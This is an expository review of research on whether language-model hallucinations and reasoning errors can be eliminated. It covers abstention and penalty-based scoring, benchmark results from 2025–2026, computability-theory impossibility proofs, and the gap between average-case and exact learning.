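Adding "I don't know" to the pretraining text is not enough to prevent falsehoods. Suppose the text contains answers to 70% of questions about obscure people and "I don't know" for the rest. A calibrated model will reproduce those proportions, and when it answers a question about someone absent from its training data, it will make up the answer, such as a date.

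OpenAI claims that accuracy will never reach 100% and that hallucinations are not inevitable. Both can be true because a model can abstain. If nobody could determine the answers to 50 of 1,000 questions, a perfect system would abstain on those 50 and answer the other 950 correctly. Its accuracy would be 95%, and its hallucination rate would be zero.

A much simpler system, a table of capital cities that returns "I don't know" to every other question, proves that zero errors are possible. But this shows that errors are "not inevitable" only in a weak sense, because it leaves open how many useful answers a general-purpose model would have to give up to avoid them. Guo and Li's result suggests that the number could be large for facts the model has to hold in its own parameters.

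In *Classification with Abstention under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026) set a separate limit on the error rate for each of two classes and ask how rarely a classifier can abstain while staying within both limits. To keep misdiagnoses to 10% of the patients with each illness, the clinic in the earlier fever and rash example must decline to diagnose the 160 in 1,000 patients who have only a rash. With a limit of 6%, it must also decline to diagnose the 160 who have only a fever, if it follows a fixed rule.

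Kalan and colleagues show that a learner with finite data can stay within such limits with high probability, on average over some random choices of its own. To do so, it abstains more often than it would if it knew the true probabilities, instead of making extra errors. In the worst case, the excess abstention shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so halving it takes four times the data.

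### Scoring answers and abstentions

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found only one that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. They argue that hallucination persists after pretraining because developers choose models and training methods by such scores.

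They propose subtracting a penalty L for each wrong answer and stating the penalty in the question. A correct answer scores 1 and an abstention scores 0. If a model has confidence c in its answer, its expected score is c − L(1 − c), which is positive only when c is above L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the model should answer. At 60%, it is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. A test can create the same incentive by giving 1 for a correct answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer.

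Penalising wrong answers can change which answering policy scores higher. Suppose a model is 90% confident on 50 questions and 30% confident on another 50, and is right that often. If it answers everything, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong. If it answers only the first 50, it gets 45 right and 5 wrong, so it loses 15 correct answers but avoids 35 false ones. Answering everything scores higher on ordinary accuracy, 60 to 45. If each correct answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses 3, answering everything scores −60 and answering only the first 50 scores 30.

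### The SimpleQA experiment

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models of the time on SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions. They compared each model's ordinary answers with a simple precaution. The model answered twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system abstained if they did not. The published scores imply these changes when the questions did not mention a penalty:

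| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The precaution reduced both wrong answers and accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. For each correct answer lost, it removed about two to four false ones.

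The result changed when the questions stated the scoring rule. When the rule was to guess, the precaution meant choosing between two answers, and accuracy rose by one or two percentage points. With a stated penalty of 1, the precaution raised the average score of all four models by 3 to 12 points out of 100.

The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores without the precaution, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the answers given were wrong, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. The experiment supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage caution. It also suggests that changing the scoring rule at test time is not enough, since the models remained overconfident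 even when they were told the rule. Training them under such rules might work better, but the experiment did not include such training.

Without an instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. When instructed to guess, it answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% wrongly. Abstaining therefore avoided almost ten false answers for every correct one lost.

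### False answers and abstentions in late 2026

Published hallucination rates have fallen, but they depend heavily on the measure. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then revised it to 2% later the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). The figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was also revised, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said the fixes were meant to give the best estimate of the available model's performance.

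Independent tests on difficult questions give less favorable results. The original AA-Omniscience test from Artificial Analysis had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and an October 2026 update removed those that had become too easy. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Its accuracy is 79%, so it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and leaves about 9% unanswered or only partly answered.

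The test's separate "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. The rate works out to about 57% for Fable 5.2 and is 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, so Carbon gives wrong answers to at most 4% of all the questions. But Carbon's net score is not among the three highest, the lowest of which is 64, so it cannot have answered more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly.

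A model can have a low rate on this measure without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. This is similar to OpenAI's earlier prediction that a model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to work out how far to trust its answer.

Greater willingness to answer can also cancel out gains in knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the older set of questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5. But when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 72.6% of the time, compared with 63.6% for Fable 5. As a share of all questions, correct and wrong answers both rose by about 1.8 percentage points, so the net score stayed level.

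Whether Fable 5.2 answers too readily depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 3 points, its late-2026 answers would score about 43 points per 100 questions, compared with zero for always abstaining. With a penalty of 9, they would score about −29. The test did not state either penalty, so the model could not adjust to it. Still, someone who needs 90% confidence in every answer could not use those answers without a further check.

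## Do proofs from computability show that errors can never be removed?

A model that invents birthdays lacks either the facts or the memory to store them. Other proofs, from computability theory (the study of which problems computer programs can solve), conclude that a model will make errors even with unlimited data, memory and time. Many writers cite these proofs when they say that nobody will ever eliminate hallucination.

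### A truth that contradicts every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a program that receives a text and always returns one. A "ground truth function" assigns a single correct output to every possible input. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from the correct one on at least one input. They prove that no model can learn to match every such function.

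The proof is a diagonal argument, a method that Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to compare infinite sets. Every program and every input is a finite string of characters, so we can number the models 1, 2, 3 and so on, and number the inputs in the same way. We then define the correct answer to input n as something that none of the first n models outputs. In this example, all answers are whole numbers, and the correct one is the smallest number that the rule allows:

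| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Correct answer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Model 3 is right on inputs 1 and 2 but wrong on input 3 and every later input, because the rule keeps excluding its answers. In general, model n is wrong on input n and every input after it, so every model makes infinitely many errors. More training does not help, because Xu and colleagues give each stage of training its own row. Using a bigger model or having several models vote does not help either, because the result is still one of the rows.

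The construction builds a truth that contradicts every model on a given list. Xu and colleagues apply it to any list that a program can generate. A program can then also compute the truth, by running the first n models on input n and picking an output that none of them gave. That program makes no errors when this is the truth, but it is not on the list. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a stronger version, in which one truth function contradicts every possible program. No program can compute that function, because the function would contradict that program too.

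The proof does not show whether any real subject has a truth of this kind. In the table, the answer to input 3 has nothing to do with the question in input 3. The rule for leap years also assigns an answer to every input, but a one-line program is right about every year. Xu and colleagues reason that their formal world is part of the real one, so real models must hallucinate too. That follows for a model that has to solve every computable problem, but a model with a narrower job might still be right on every input, which is the goal of exact learning.

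*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses a diagonal argument to claim that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". But the argument doesn't show how often models hallucinate, and the paper notes that the argument assumes a truth function outside the list of models.

The proof does not depend on how a program produces its outputs. A row of the table can be a neural network, a set of hand-written rules or a database, and the proof shows each of them to be wrong in the same way. The theorem therefore gives no reason to blame errors on statistical association.

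Bowen Xu, who wrote the open-world paper and is not the Xu of this theorem, raises three objections to the theorem. First, many questions have more than one acceptable answer. Second, a model can reply "I don't know", which is different from the correct answer but not simply wrong. Third, real models read and write texts of limited length, so the number of possible inputs is finite and no model can make infinitely many errors on them. In theory, a large enough table could hold all the answers, but this is no help in practice, because an alphabet of 27 characters allows about 10^143 possible questions of 100 characters.

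Xu and colleagues allow for abstention, but they argue that a model that answers any question outside its training data will be wrong in some formal world. By that standard, a pocket calculator also hallucinates when it gives 408 for 17 × 24, because one can define a formal world in which that answer is wrong.

### What the halting problem adds

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will finish or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case. *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla, 2024) bases an argument on this proof. Language models of the usual design can in principle simulate any program, so no general method can predict when a model will stop writing. The model therefore cannot determine in advance how long its answer will be or what it will contain. The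 paper concludes that the model can generate anything, including falsehoods.

The last step does not follow. A program could run another program one step at a time and print "still running after 1 step", "still running after 2 steps" and so on until the other program stops. No general method can predict how long its output will be, yet everything it prints is true. Real language models also have a maximum output length, so anyone can find out what a model will write by running it.

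Another of their arguments concerns the statement "there are true facts beyond my training data". If it is false, a model that outputs it has hallucinated, but they count it as a hallucination even if it is true, because nothing in the training data can verify it. On the usual definition, a true statement is not a hallucination. Karpowicz (2025) observes in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* that their reasoning is more about detecting and checking hallucinations than about how a model produces an answer.

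A model that has to answer yes or no when asked whether a program will stop must be wrong about infinitely many programs. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the halting problem to prove this. If the model were wrong about only finitely many programs, someone could put the right answers for those programs in a table, and the model and table together would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This result is stronger than the diagonal argument in one respect, because whether a program stops is a real question with a fixed answer that nobody chose to make the model wrong.

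Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers a system that can also abstain. Such a system can avoid errors completely, but this limits how many questions it can answer. His main example is a formal theory of arithmetic, in which some statements have a proof, some have a disproof and some have neither. No program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one, even if any answer is allowed for the rest. To avoid errors, it must abstain on some statements that have a proof or a disproof. A program that need not always finish could search through all possible proofs and eventually find any proof or disproof that exists, but it would search forever on statements with neither. Turing described the same choice between an occasional wrong answer and no answer in a 1947 lecture.

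Imamura notes that his proof does not depend on the system's architecture and does not apply to some branches of mathematics. For example, an algorithm can determine whether any statement is true in arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. Xu and colleagues still list this kind of arithmetic as prone to hallucination, because the time any general method needs grows extremely fast with the length of the statement. That is a limit on speed, and a system that runs out of time can report that instead of guessing.

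### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

Suzuki and colleagues accept that every model errs on infinitely many inputs in some world, but deny that this explains the errors people see. Suppose input n has probability 1/2^n, so that input 1 accounts for half of all draws and input 2 for a quarter. If a model is right on the first 19 inputs and wrong on all the rest, the total probability of an error is 1/2^20 + 1/2^21 + 1/2^22 + … = 1/2^19, or one in 524,288. The model errs about twice in a million draws. If the errors began at the fortieth input instead, it would err about twice in a trillion draws.

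Suzuki and colleagues also prove that such low rates are achievable. For any set of correct answers and any source of questions, one training method brings the probability of error as close to zero as desired, with high probability, given enough error-free examples from that source. This holds even if no program could compute the correct answers.

The method in the proof, the Rote Memorizer, stores every question in the training data with its answer and returns an empty text for any other question. It works because, with enough examples, nearly every question that anyone is likely to ask has already appeared. If the empty text counted as an abstention, the memorizer would never make an error.

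The weakness is how much data this requires. Suppose 99.5% of questions have at most ten characters, from an alphabet of 27. Their formula then requires about 4.5 × 10^19 examples for 99% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, and each extra character allowed multiplies that number by more than 27. They also prove that no method can avoid this exponential growth without further assumptions. If the truth can be anything, knowing the answers to some questions doesn't help predict the answers to others, just as knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's.

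Real questions have patterns, and Suzuki and colleagues argue that a useful theory would have to exploit them. Their theorem doesn't establish how much data would be enough in that case. Even in the setting it covers, nobody can name a sufficient amount in advance without knowing roughly how long the questions will be. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) uses the halting problem to prove that several such bounds, for algorithms that learn to generate valid text, cannot be computed by any program.

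Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not an innate limit from computability. They are right that the diagonal proof cannot explain why a model gets 12% of factual questions wrong. But their theorem does not show that anyone could obtain the data needed to correct those errors.

Panigrahi and colleagues also distinguish the number of errors from their rate in their work on generating valid strings. They construct a collection of languages for which no algorithm can keep the number of errors finite, although some algorithm can bring the error rate down to zero in the long run. They warn that a low rate can mislead, because an algorithm that may repeat itself can achieve one by producing the same few correct strings over and over, while many of its distinct outputs are wrong.

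### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no system can have all three of the properties in their title. The theorem depends on strict definitions:

- An accurate system never makes a false claim, though it may abstain.
- A trusted system is one that some group of people assume to be accurate.
- A human-level system has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

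Let A be an accurate system that judges whether programs always stop. For simplicity, suppose that A itself always finishes and gives the same output each time. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program that refers to itself:

1. The program runs A on the question of whether this very program always stops.
2. If A outputs "it always stops", the program enters an endless loop.
3. If A outputs anything else, including "don't know", the program stops at once.

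If A output "it always stops", the program would loop forever and A would have made a false claim. An accurate system cannot do that, so A must output something else, and the program stops. "It does not always stop" would then be false, so A must answer "don't know". Anyone who assumes A is accurate can therefore prove that the program stops. A cannot give that answer, so by the definition above it is not human-level.

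People can be in A's position too. Suppose someone asks Anna, "Will Anna answer 'no' to this question?" Both "yes" and "no" would be wrong. If she keeps quiet, the correct answer is "no", and her colleague Ben can say so. He can give the answer because his reply doesn't affect whether it is true, not because he reasons better than Anna.

A developer could add the missing answer to A, but the improved system would have its own self-referring program. The theorem also has a finite version, to which the objection about finite inputs does not apply. For any time limit T, there is a program that does not stop within T steps. People who trust A can prove in a few lines that it does not stop in time, but A must abstain unless it runs for nearly T steps itself.

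The limit also holds when less accuracy is required. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system whose probabilities only need to be within 25 percentage points of the truth. If this system always finishes, it always abstains on some program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99%.

This resembles an older argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. Lucas (1961) and Penrose (1989) argued that people can see that these statements are true, so human mathematical insight exceeds what any machine can do. The standard objection is that a Gödel statement is guaranteed to be true only if the system is consistent. To outdo a machine that reasoned exactly as they do, people would have to know that their own reasoning is sound, and they cannot be certain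 of that.

Panigrahy and Sharan avoid the objection by making trust an explicit assumption, and they do not claim that people can outdo every machine. The human proof therefore depends on A actually being accurate. If it is not, A may output "it always stops", which sends the program into its loop, and the people who trusted A will have "proved" something false.

The theorem also does not imply that A must make errors. An accurate system can abstain on the self-referring program and remain accurate, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that it could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. It would not count as "human-level", however, because a single unsolved puzzle is enough to fail the definition.

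### Escape through an outside source

In the 2026 AAAI conference proceedings, Shi and colleagues arrange the limits in a "hierarchy of inevitability". Two of its levels come from the diagonal argument and the halting problem. The third comes from storage, because a model cannot reproduce a random text that contains more information than the model can hold. This limit is related to the one on isolated facts. A larger model can raise the storage limit, but it is still subject to the other two.

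To avoid these errors, they propose an oracle, which in computability theory is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. They prove that for some truth functions every model without the oracle must hallucinate, while a model with it never does. But the proof defines the truth as whatever the oracle outputs, and the successful model copies the oracle, so it is correct by definition.

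Shi and colleagues present this as a theory of retrieval, in which a model looks up documents before answering. A real document store can contain mistakes, and a search can miss the right page. In their experiment, a language model answered 1,000 questions about invented scientific facts. With retrieval, it was about 98.6% accurate. When they added 15% noise to the data, its robustness score was 76.5%. Retrieval helps with facts that the model never learned, but these figures do not support their description of it as an "absolute escape".

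Xu and colleagues likewise say that their theorem for individual models no longer applies once a model receives information about the truth from outside its training examples. This is reasonable if the outside source has that information. But an ordinary database and search program are also computable, so the diagonal argument still applies to the whole system, and some other truth function contradicts it.

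Even a true oracle would leave some questions undecidable. Banerjee and colleagues point out that an oracle for the halting problem can determine whether ordinary programs stop, but cannot, in general, determine whether programs that use the same oracle stop. Imamura proves a similar result for systems that can abstain. At each level of a standard hierarchy of oracles, there are questions on which a system must give up either accuracy or coverage.

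### The open-world argument

Suzuki and colleagues assume that future questions come from the same source as the training data. Bowen Xu rejects that assumption for any system meant to cope with an unbounded world. He borrows Bertrand Russell's story of a turkey that is fed at the same hour every day and expects to be fed again on the day the farmer kills it. No amount of past data guarantees that a pattern will hold in the next case.

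Bowen Xu distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. In false memorization, a model contradicts a fact in its training data, and further training can in principle correct this. In false generalization, several patterns fit the data and the model adopts one that turns out to be wrong. He considers the second kind inevitable in an open world. He argues that a separate program for detecting errors would not remove it, because the detector also has to generalize to cases it has never seen.

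This is the philosopher David Hume's problem of induction, and it does not depend on the theory of computation. It is closer than the diagonal argument to the errors that people worry about, since the world does sometimes depart from past data without anyone designing it to. But the lack of a guarantee does not imply an error, because a pattern that could fail tomorrow may hold for as long as anyone uses the system. "Inevitable" is therefore too strong, unless we add that some pattern on which the system relies will eventually fail.

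Bowen Xu also rejects abstention as a general solution, because a system that answered only from memory would be little more than a database. He writes that a system that knows 1 + 1 = 2 and x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2. It should, but that answer follows logically from the two facts and requires no prediction. A system could make such deductions and abstain on all other questions without risking a false generalization. It would be more useful than a database, but it could not make predictions such as weather forecasts.

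The argument applies to any person or machine that draws general conclusions from limited experience. Bowen Xu's example of a false generalization is the belief, which people held for centuries, that the Earth is the centre of the universe.

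## Why does being right on average not mean being right in every case?

The proofs from computability apply to every program, and the bound on missing facts applies to every method that learns from the same text. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) make an argument specific to statistical learning. Deduction, which means deriving conclusions from given facts and rules, requires every step to be correct, because one false step can make the conclusion false. Training aims only for a low average error, and they argue that this mismatch causes the mistakes language models make on simple reasoning problems.

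### Average loss and worst-case loss

Suppose a model has parameters θ, and ℓ((x, y), θ) is its loss on a question x with the correct answer y. Statistical learning tries to minimize

L(θ) = E[ℓ((X, Y), θ)]

This is the expected loss on a random question X, with answer Y, from the training distribution. Developers can't compute it directly, so they minimize the average loss over their n examples. For any fixed θ, the gap between the two averages is usually at most proportional to 1/√n, so with plenty of examples the training average is a good estimate of the average loss on new questions from the same source.

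Exact learning, a goal that Dana Angluin introduced in 1988, replaces the average over questions with the worst case:

L*(θ) = sup_x E[ℓ((x, Y), θ)]

Here "sup" means the highest value over all possible questions x, however rare. The remaining E matters only when a question has more than one correct answer. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0, a model that is right on a million questions and wrong on one has a worst-case loss of 1.

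An exact model has a low error rate on any source of questions, because the average loss over a mixture of questions cannexceed the loss on the worst question in it. A source that contains only the questions a model gets wrong gives any model that is not exact a high error rate.

György and colleagues ask for exactness only where rules determine the answer to every well-formed question, as in arithmetic, formal logic or calculating an insurance payout from the terms of a policy. They accept that exactness is impossible in general where only data define the right answer, as in image recognition.

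### A learner that is always wrong about ties

Their main example compares two numbers. If each number has ten binary digits, it lies between 0 and 1,023. One rule outputs "yes" when the left number is at least as large as the right one, and the other outputs "yes" only when the left number is larger. The rules disagree only on ties, which make up 1,024 of the 1,048,576 possible pairs, or about 0.1%.

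Suppose the correct rule is "at least as large" and a learner sees 300 random pairs with their correct answers. The probability that none of them is a tie is (1 − 1/1,024)^300, or about 75%. In that case, the rule "larger" would give the same answers, so the data don't favour either rule. A learner that settles on "larger" will answer about 99.9% of random pairs correctly but get every tie wrong.

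As with the leap-year program, the error rate depends on where the cases come from. If a shop used this program to check whether payments cover bills, and 90% of customers paid exactly what they owed, the program would wrongly reject 90% of payments.

"Larger" is a statistical shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers on most training cases but is not the rule that decides the correct answer. György and colleagues use the term for a learner whose worst-case loss is as bad as random guessing, and this learner does even worse than that on ties. They point out that the training distribution left nothing out, since every tie had the same chance of appearing as every other pair. This failure can therefore happen without the gaps in the training distribution that people often blame for such failures.

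### How many examples exact learning needs

György and colleagues generalize the example into a theorem about any set of candidate rules. Let p be the probability that the two rules that disagree least often give different answers on a random input. If a learner sees fewer than 1/(2p) random examples, then for at least one choice of the correct rule, it has at least a 25% chance of failing to identify that rule. In the comparison example, p is 1/1,024, so the theorem applies to samples of fewer than 512 examples.

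The proof considers samples that contain no input on which the two rules disagree. With such a sample, the learner sees the same data under either rule, so it returns the same answer, which must be wrong for one of them. The probability of such a sample is (1 − p)^n, which is at least 1 − np and so at least one half when n is no more than 1/(2p). The learner's chances of failing under each rule therefore add up to at least one half, so one of them is at least a quarter. With 300 pairs, the same reasoning gives a chance of failure of at least 37% under one of the rules.

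Every extra binary digit doubles the number of examples. With 32 digits in each number, a tie occurs once in 4.3 billion random pairs, and the limit rises from 512 examples to 2.1 billion. Reaching a low average error takes far fewer examples. Both rules are linear classifiers, which multiply each digit by a fixed weight, add the results and compare the sum with a threshold. For such classifiers, the number of examples needed to reach a given average error grows only roughly in proportion to the number of digits.

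The theorem leaves a loophole, because a program that ignores its data and always returns "at least as large" is exact whenever that is the correct rule. A second theorem closes this loophole for learners with no preference for a particular rule, which György and colleagues call symmetric. Recoding a symmetric learner's training data, for example by swapping "yes" and "no", recodes the rule it returns in the same way.

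When training starts from random parameters, transformers, the neural networks inside most language models, have no built-in preference for one label over the other or for one input symbol over another. Swapping 0 and 1 in every number reverses the order of the numbers, so "left is at least as large" becomes "right is at least as large". Swapping "yes" and "no" as well turns this into "left is larger". The rules "left is at least as large" and "left is larger" are therefore equally hard for a learner that treats the symbols and the labels alike, and the limit of 512 examples applies to each.

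### Training that undoes a correct solution

Even a model that already has the correct rule can lose it through further training. György and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Guy Van den Broeck, who set a transformer's parameters so that it solved a type of logic problem exactly. Ordinary next-token training on examples of that problem could then destroy the solution.

Training can lower a model's average loss while introducing an error, because the usual loss depends on the probability the model gives the correct answer, not just on whether its answer is right. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, giving the right answer a probability of 90% each time. Its average loss is 0.105. If more training raises the probability to 99% on 999 questions but lowers it to 10% on the last, the average loss falls to 0.012, although the model now gets one question wrong. Giving 99%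 to all 1,000 right answers would lower the loss further, but there may be no network weights that do this, or training may not find them.

György and colleagues show that, when a linear classifier is trained with the usual loss, gradient descent moves towards the boundary between "yes" and "no" that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side. That boundary misclassifies some unseen inputs unless the training examples are very numerous or carefully chosen. In their simulations of the comparison task, the number of examples needed for an exact boundary grew exponentially with the length of the numbers. Training to minimise the number of wrong answers would avoid the problem, but a small change to the parameters usually leaves that number unchanged, so it gives gradient descent no direction in which to adjust them.

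They also trained a transformer on small logic problems, such as whether "grumpy" follows from "frail" and "if frail then grumpy". These problems can be generated by picking facts and rules at random and working out which statements are true, or by first deciding which statements are true and then picking rules to fit. Both methods can cover the whole range of problems, but in earlier work by Honghua Zhang and colleagues, networks with almost perfect scores on problems from one method did badly on problems from the other.

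György and colleagues had their model write out each step of the deduction. After training on only one kind of problem, it scored 100% on that kind and 99.9% on another, or about two errors in 2,048 problems. They conclude that the model is much better but still not exact. The training objective was the same kind of average as before, so most of the improvement came from showing the model how to reach the answer.

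### Long but simple tasks in 2025

Three of the four people behind the argument also took part in a study of whether leading models fail on easy problems. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, wrote programs that generate problems of adjustable length. A longer problem takes more steps, but none of the steps is harder. Some of the results for three models were:

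| Task | OpenAI o1 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count one word in a short paragraph | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Count six words in a longer paragraph | 95% | 30% | 35% |
| Evaluate a logical formula nested up to 4 levels deep | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Evaluate a formula nested up to 12 levels deep | 35% | 17% | 35% |
| Plan a trip to 5 of 10 cities | 100% | 34% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to 8 of 20 cities | 75% | 0% | 5% |

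The counting and travel scores are generous because a model passed if it succeeded in any of five tries. Randomly guessing among the four options would score 25% on the logic problems. Most figures come from about 20 problems, so small differences mean little, but the drops in the table are large. The best model at counting, o1, also fell below 40% when it had to count three or more words in much longer texts.

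Some failures came from shortcuts. On the logic problems, models searched for quick ways to rule out options, which works for small formulas but not large ones. On the travel problems, they often tried a few routes at random and concluded that no valid route existed. Other failures, such as a mistake in one step of a sound method, didn't involve shortcuts.

Malek and colleagues also took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words or numbers to make each one trivial. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour, and the question is whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, but proving it takes some thought. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, after which all the chameleons are maroon.

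Every model did worse on the trivial versions. OpenAI's o3 solved 87.6% of the originals and 74.2% of the trivial ones, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79.4% to 17.5%. To find out why, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the trivial puzzles with a new setting, turning the chameleons into football fans who change teams. All nine models tested on the rewritten puzzles did better than with the familiar wording. o3 rose from 75% to 80%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55% to 66%. The models could therefore solve at least some of the problems they had failed, and the resemblance to a famous puzzle had misled them.

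### Tests of newer models in 2026

Most tests use a sample of inputs, but *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) tests every input up to a given size and records where the first error occurs. Without tools and told to give only the number, GPT-5.2 correctly answered all 15,876 products of two numbers up to 126, but it gave 10,314 for 127 × 82, when the correct answer is 10,414. It also answered wrongly when asked whether the string 11000 has an even number of 1s.

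Such a test measures exactness within a limited range, which an accuracy score can hide. Two sizes of an older model, Qwen2.5, both scored 98.6% on products of numbers up to 99, but the smaller one made its first error when a number reached 34, and the larger one when a number reached 43. The result also depends on the wording of the question. Sato notes that a model with a calculator might have no limit.

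The wrong products suggest that some errors come from applying the right rule badly rather than from a shortcut. In the largest Qwen2.5 model, 90% of wrong answers were off by a multiple of ten, up to 100, compared with 58% in the smallest. Forgetting to carry in long multiplication produces the same kind of error. The small models also did better on products that appeared often in a large collection of web text, but this link almost disappeared in the large ones. Sato takes this as evidence of a shift from memorizing answers to calculating them.

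Shortcuts also persist outside arithmetic. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) examines a question that many models had answered wrongly, which is whether someone who needs their car cleaned should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Six of seven models preferred walking in all six versions of the question, although the car has to be at the car wash. As the distance varied, their preference changed along a curve of the same shape as for a trip to a coffee shop. Removing the distance moved every model towards driving, whereas changing the purpose of the trip had smaller and inconsistent effects. Distance is a good guide to whether to walk for most errands, but these models relied on it even when the purpose of the trip required driving.

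In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 questions of this type, each with an impossible premise among irrelevant numbers. One involves carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. When asked about the relevant fact without the misleading task, the models often answered correctly. These figures are a poor guide to everyday use because Wu and colleagues selected questions that made models fail.

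The newest models do much better on easy questions overall. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, arranged in groups of four close variants. It included only questions that at least one earlier model had sometimes failed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, and its average chance of answering a whole group correctly, with four tries at each of the four variants, was 92.4%. For Claude Fable 5.2, the figures were 93.4% and 73.7%.

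For groups that involve arithmetic, sorting and other work with explicit rules, Astra had a 98.3% chance of getting all 16 tries right. These tasks are the closest to the deduction that György and colleagues have in mind. The models made 132 mistakes while carrying out simple text procedures, but 111 of these came from the smallest and fastest models. The models still show the habit that Malek and colleagues found. In about 8% of all wrong answers, they solved the familiar version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise.

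About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, such as miscounting objects that partly hide one another. Other tests also suggest that vision is a weak point. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 visual problems (about 11%), while people solved 96%. On the easiest level of *MindTopo* (2026), a test of reasoning about shapes and connections, GPT-6 Astra scored 76% on reasoning and 82% on planning, while people scored 94% and almost 100%.

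These visual failures are serious, but they are weak evidence for the argument about deduction. There is no written rule for counting the coffee mugs in a photograph from its pixels, so György and colleagues do not expect exactness on this kind of task.

A better model can also have more tasks that it solves only some of the time. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% of tasks at least once in three tries and 70.8% all three times. Its successor in the test, Claude Opus 4.8, improved on both measures, to 91.3% and 75.2%, but the share of tasks solved in only one or two of the three tries rose from 10% to 16%.

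### Can training on examples produce an exact rule?

The theorems assume that a learner receives random examples and can't choose them. A teacher who knew the rule could include a tie on purpose, and a learner that could ask questions could ask about one. The symmetry theorem describes a network at the start of training, whereas a language model has already been trained on many uses of the phrase "at least as large". A user can also put the rule in the question, so the model doesn't have to work it out from 300 unexplained pairs. The theorems therefore don't show that any particular language model has failed to learn any particular rule.

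*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) gives direct evidence that gradient descent can find an exact rule. Its small networks read one symbol at a time from a grid, write a symbol and move to another cell, much as a child does written addition. In training, they saw every symbol and movement in a worked solution, but not the internal state of the program that produced it. After training on 25 solutions to binary additions with at most three digits per number, one network passed tests with up to 5,000 digits.

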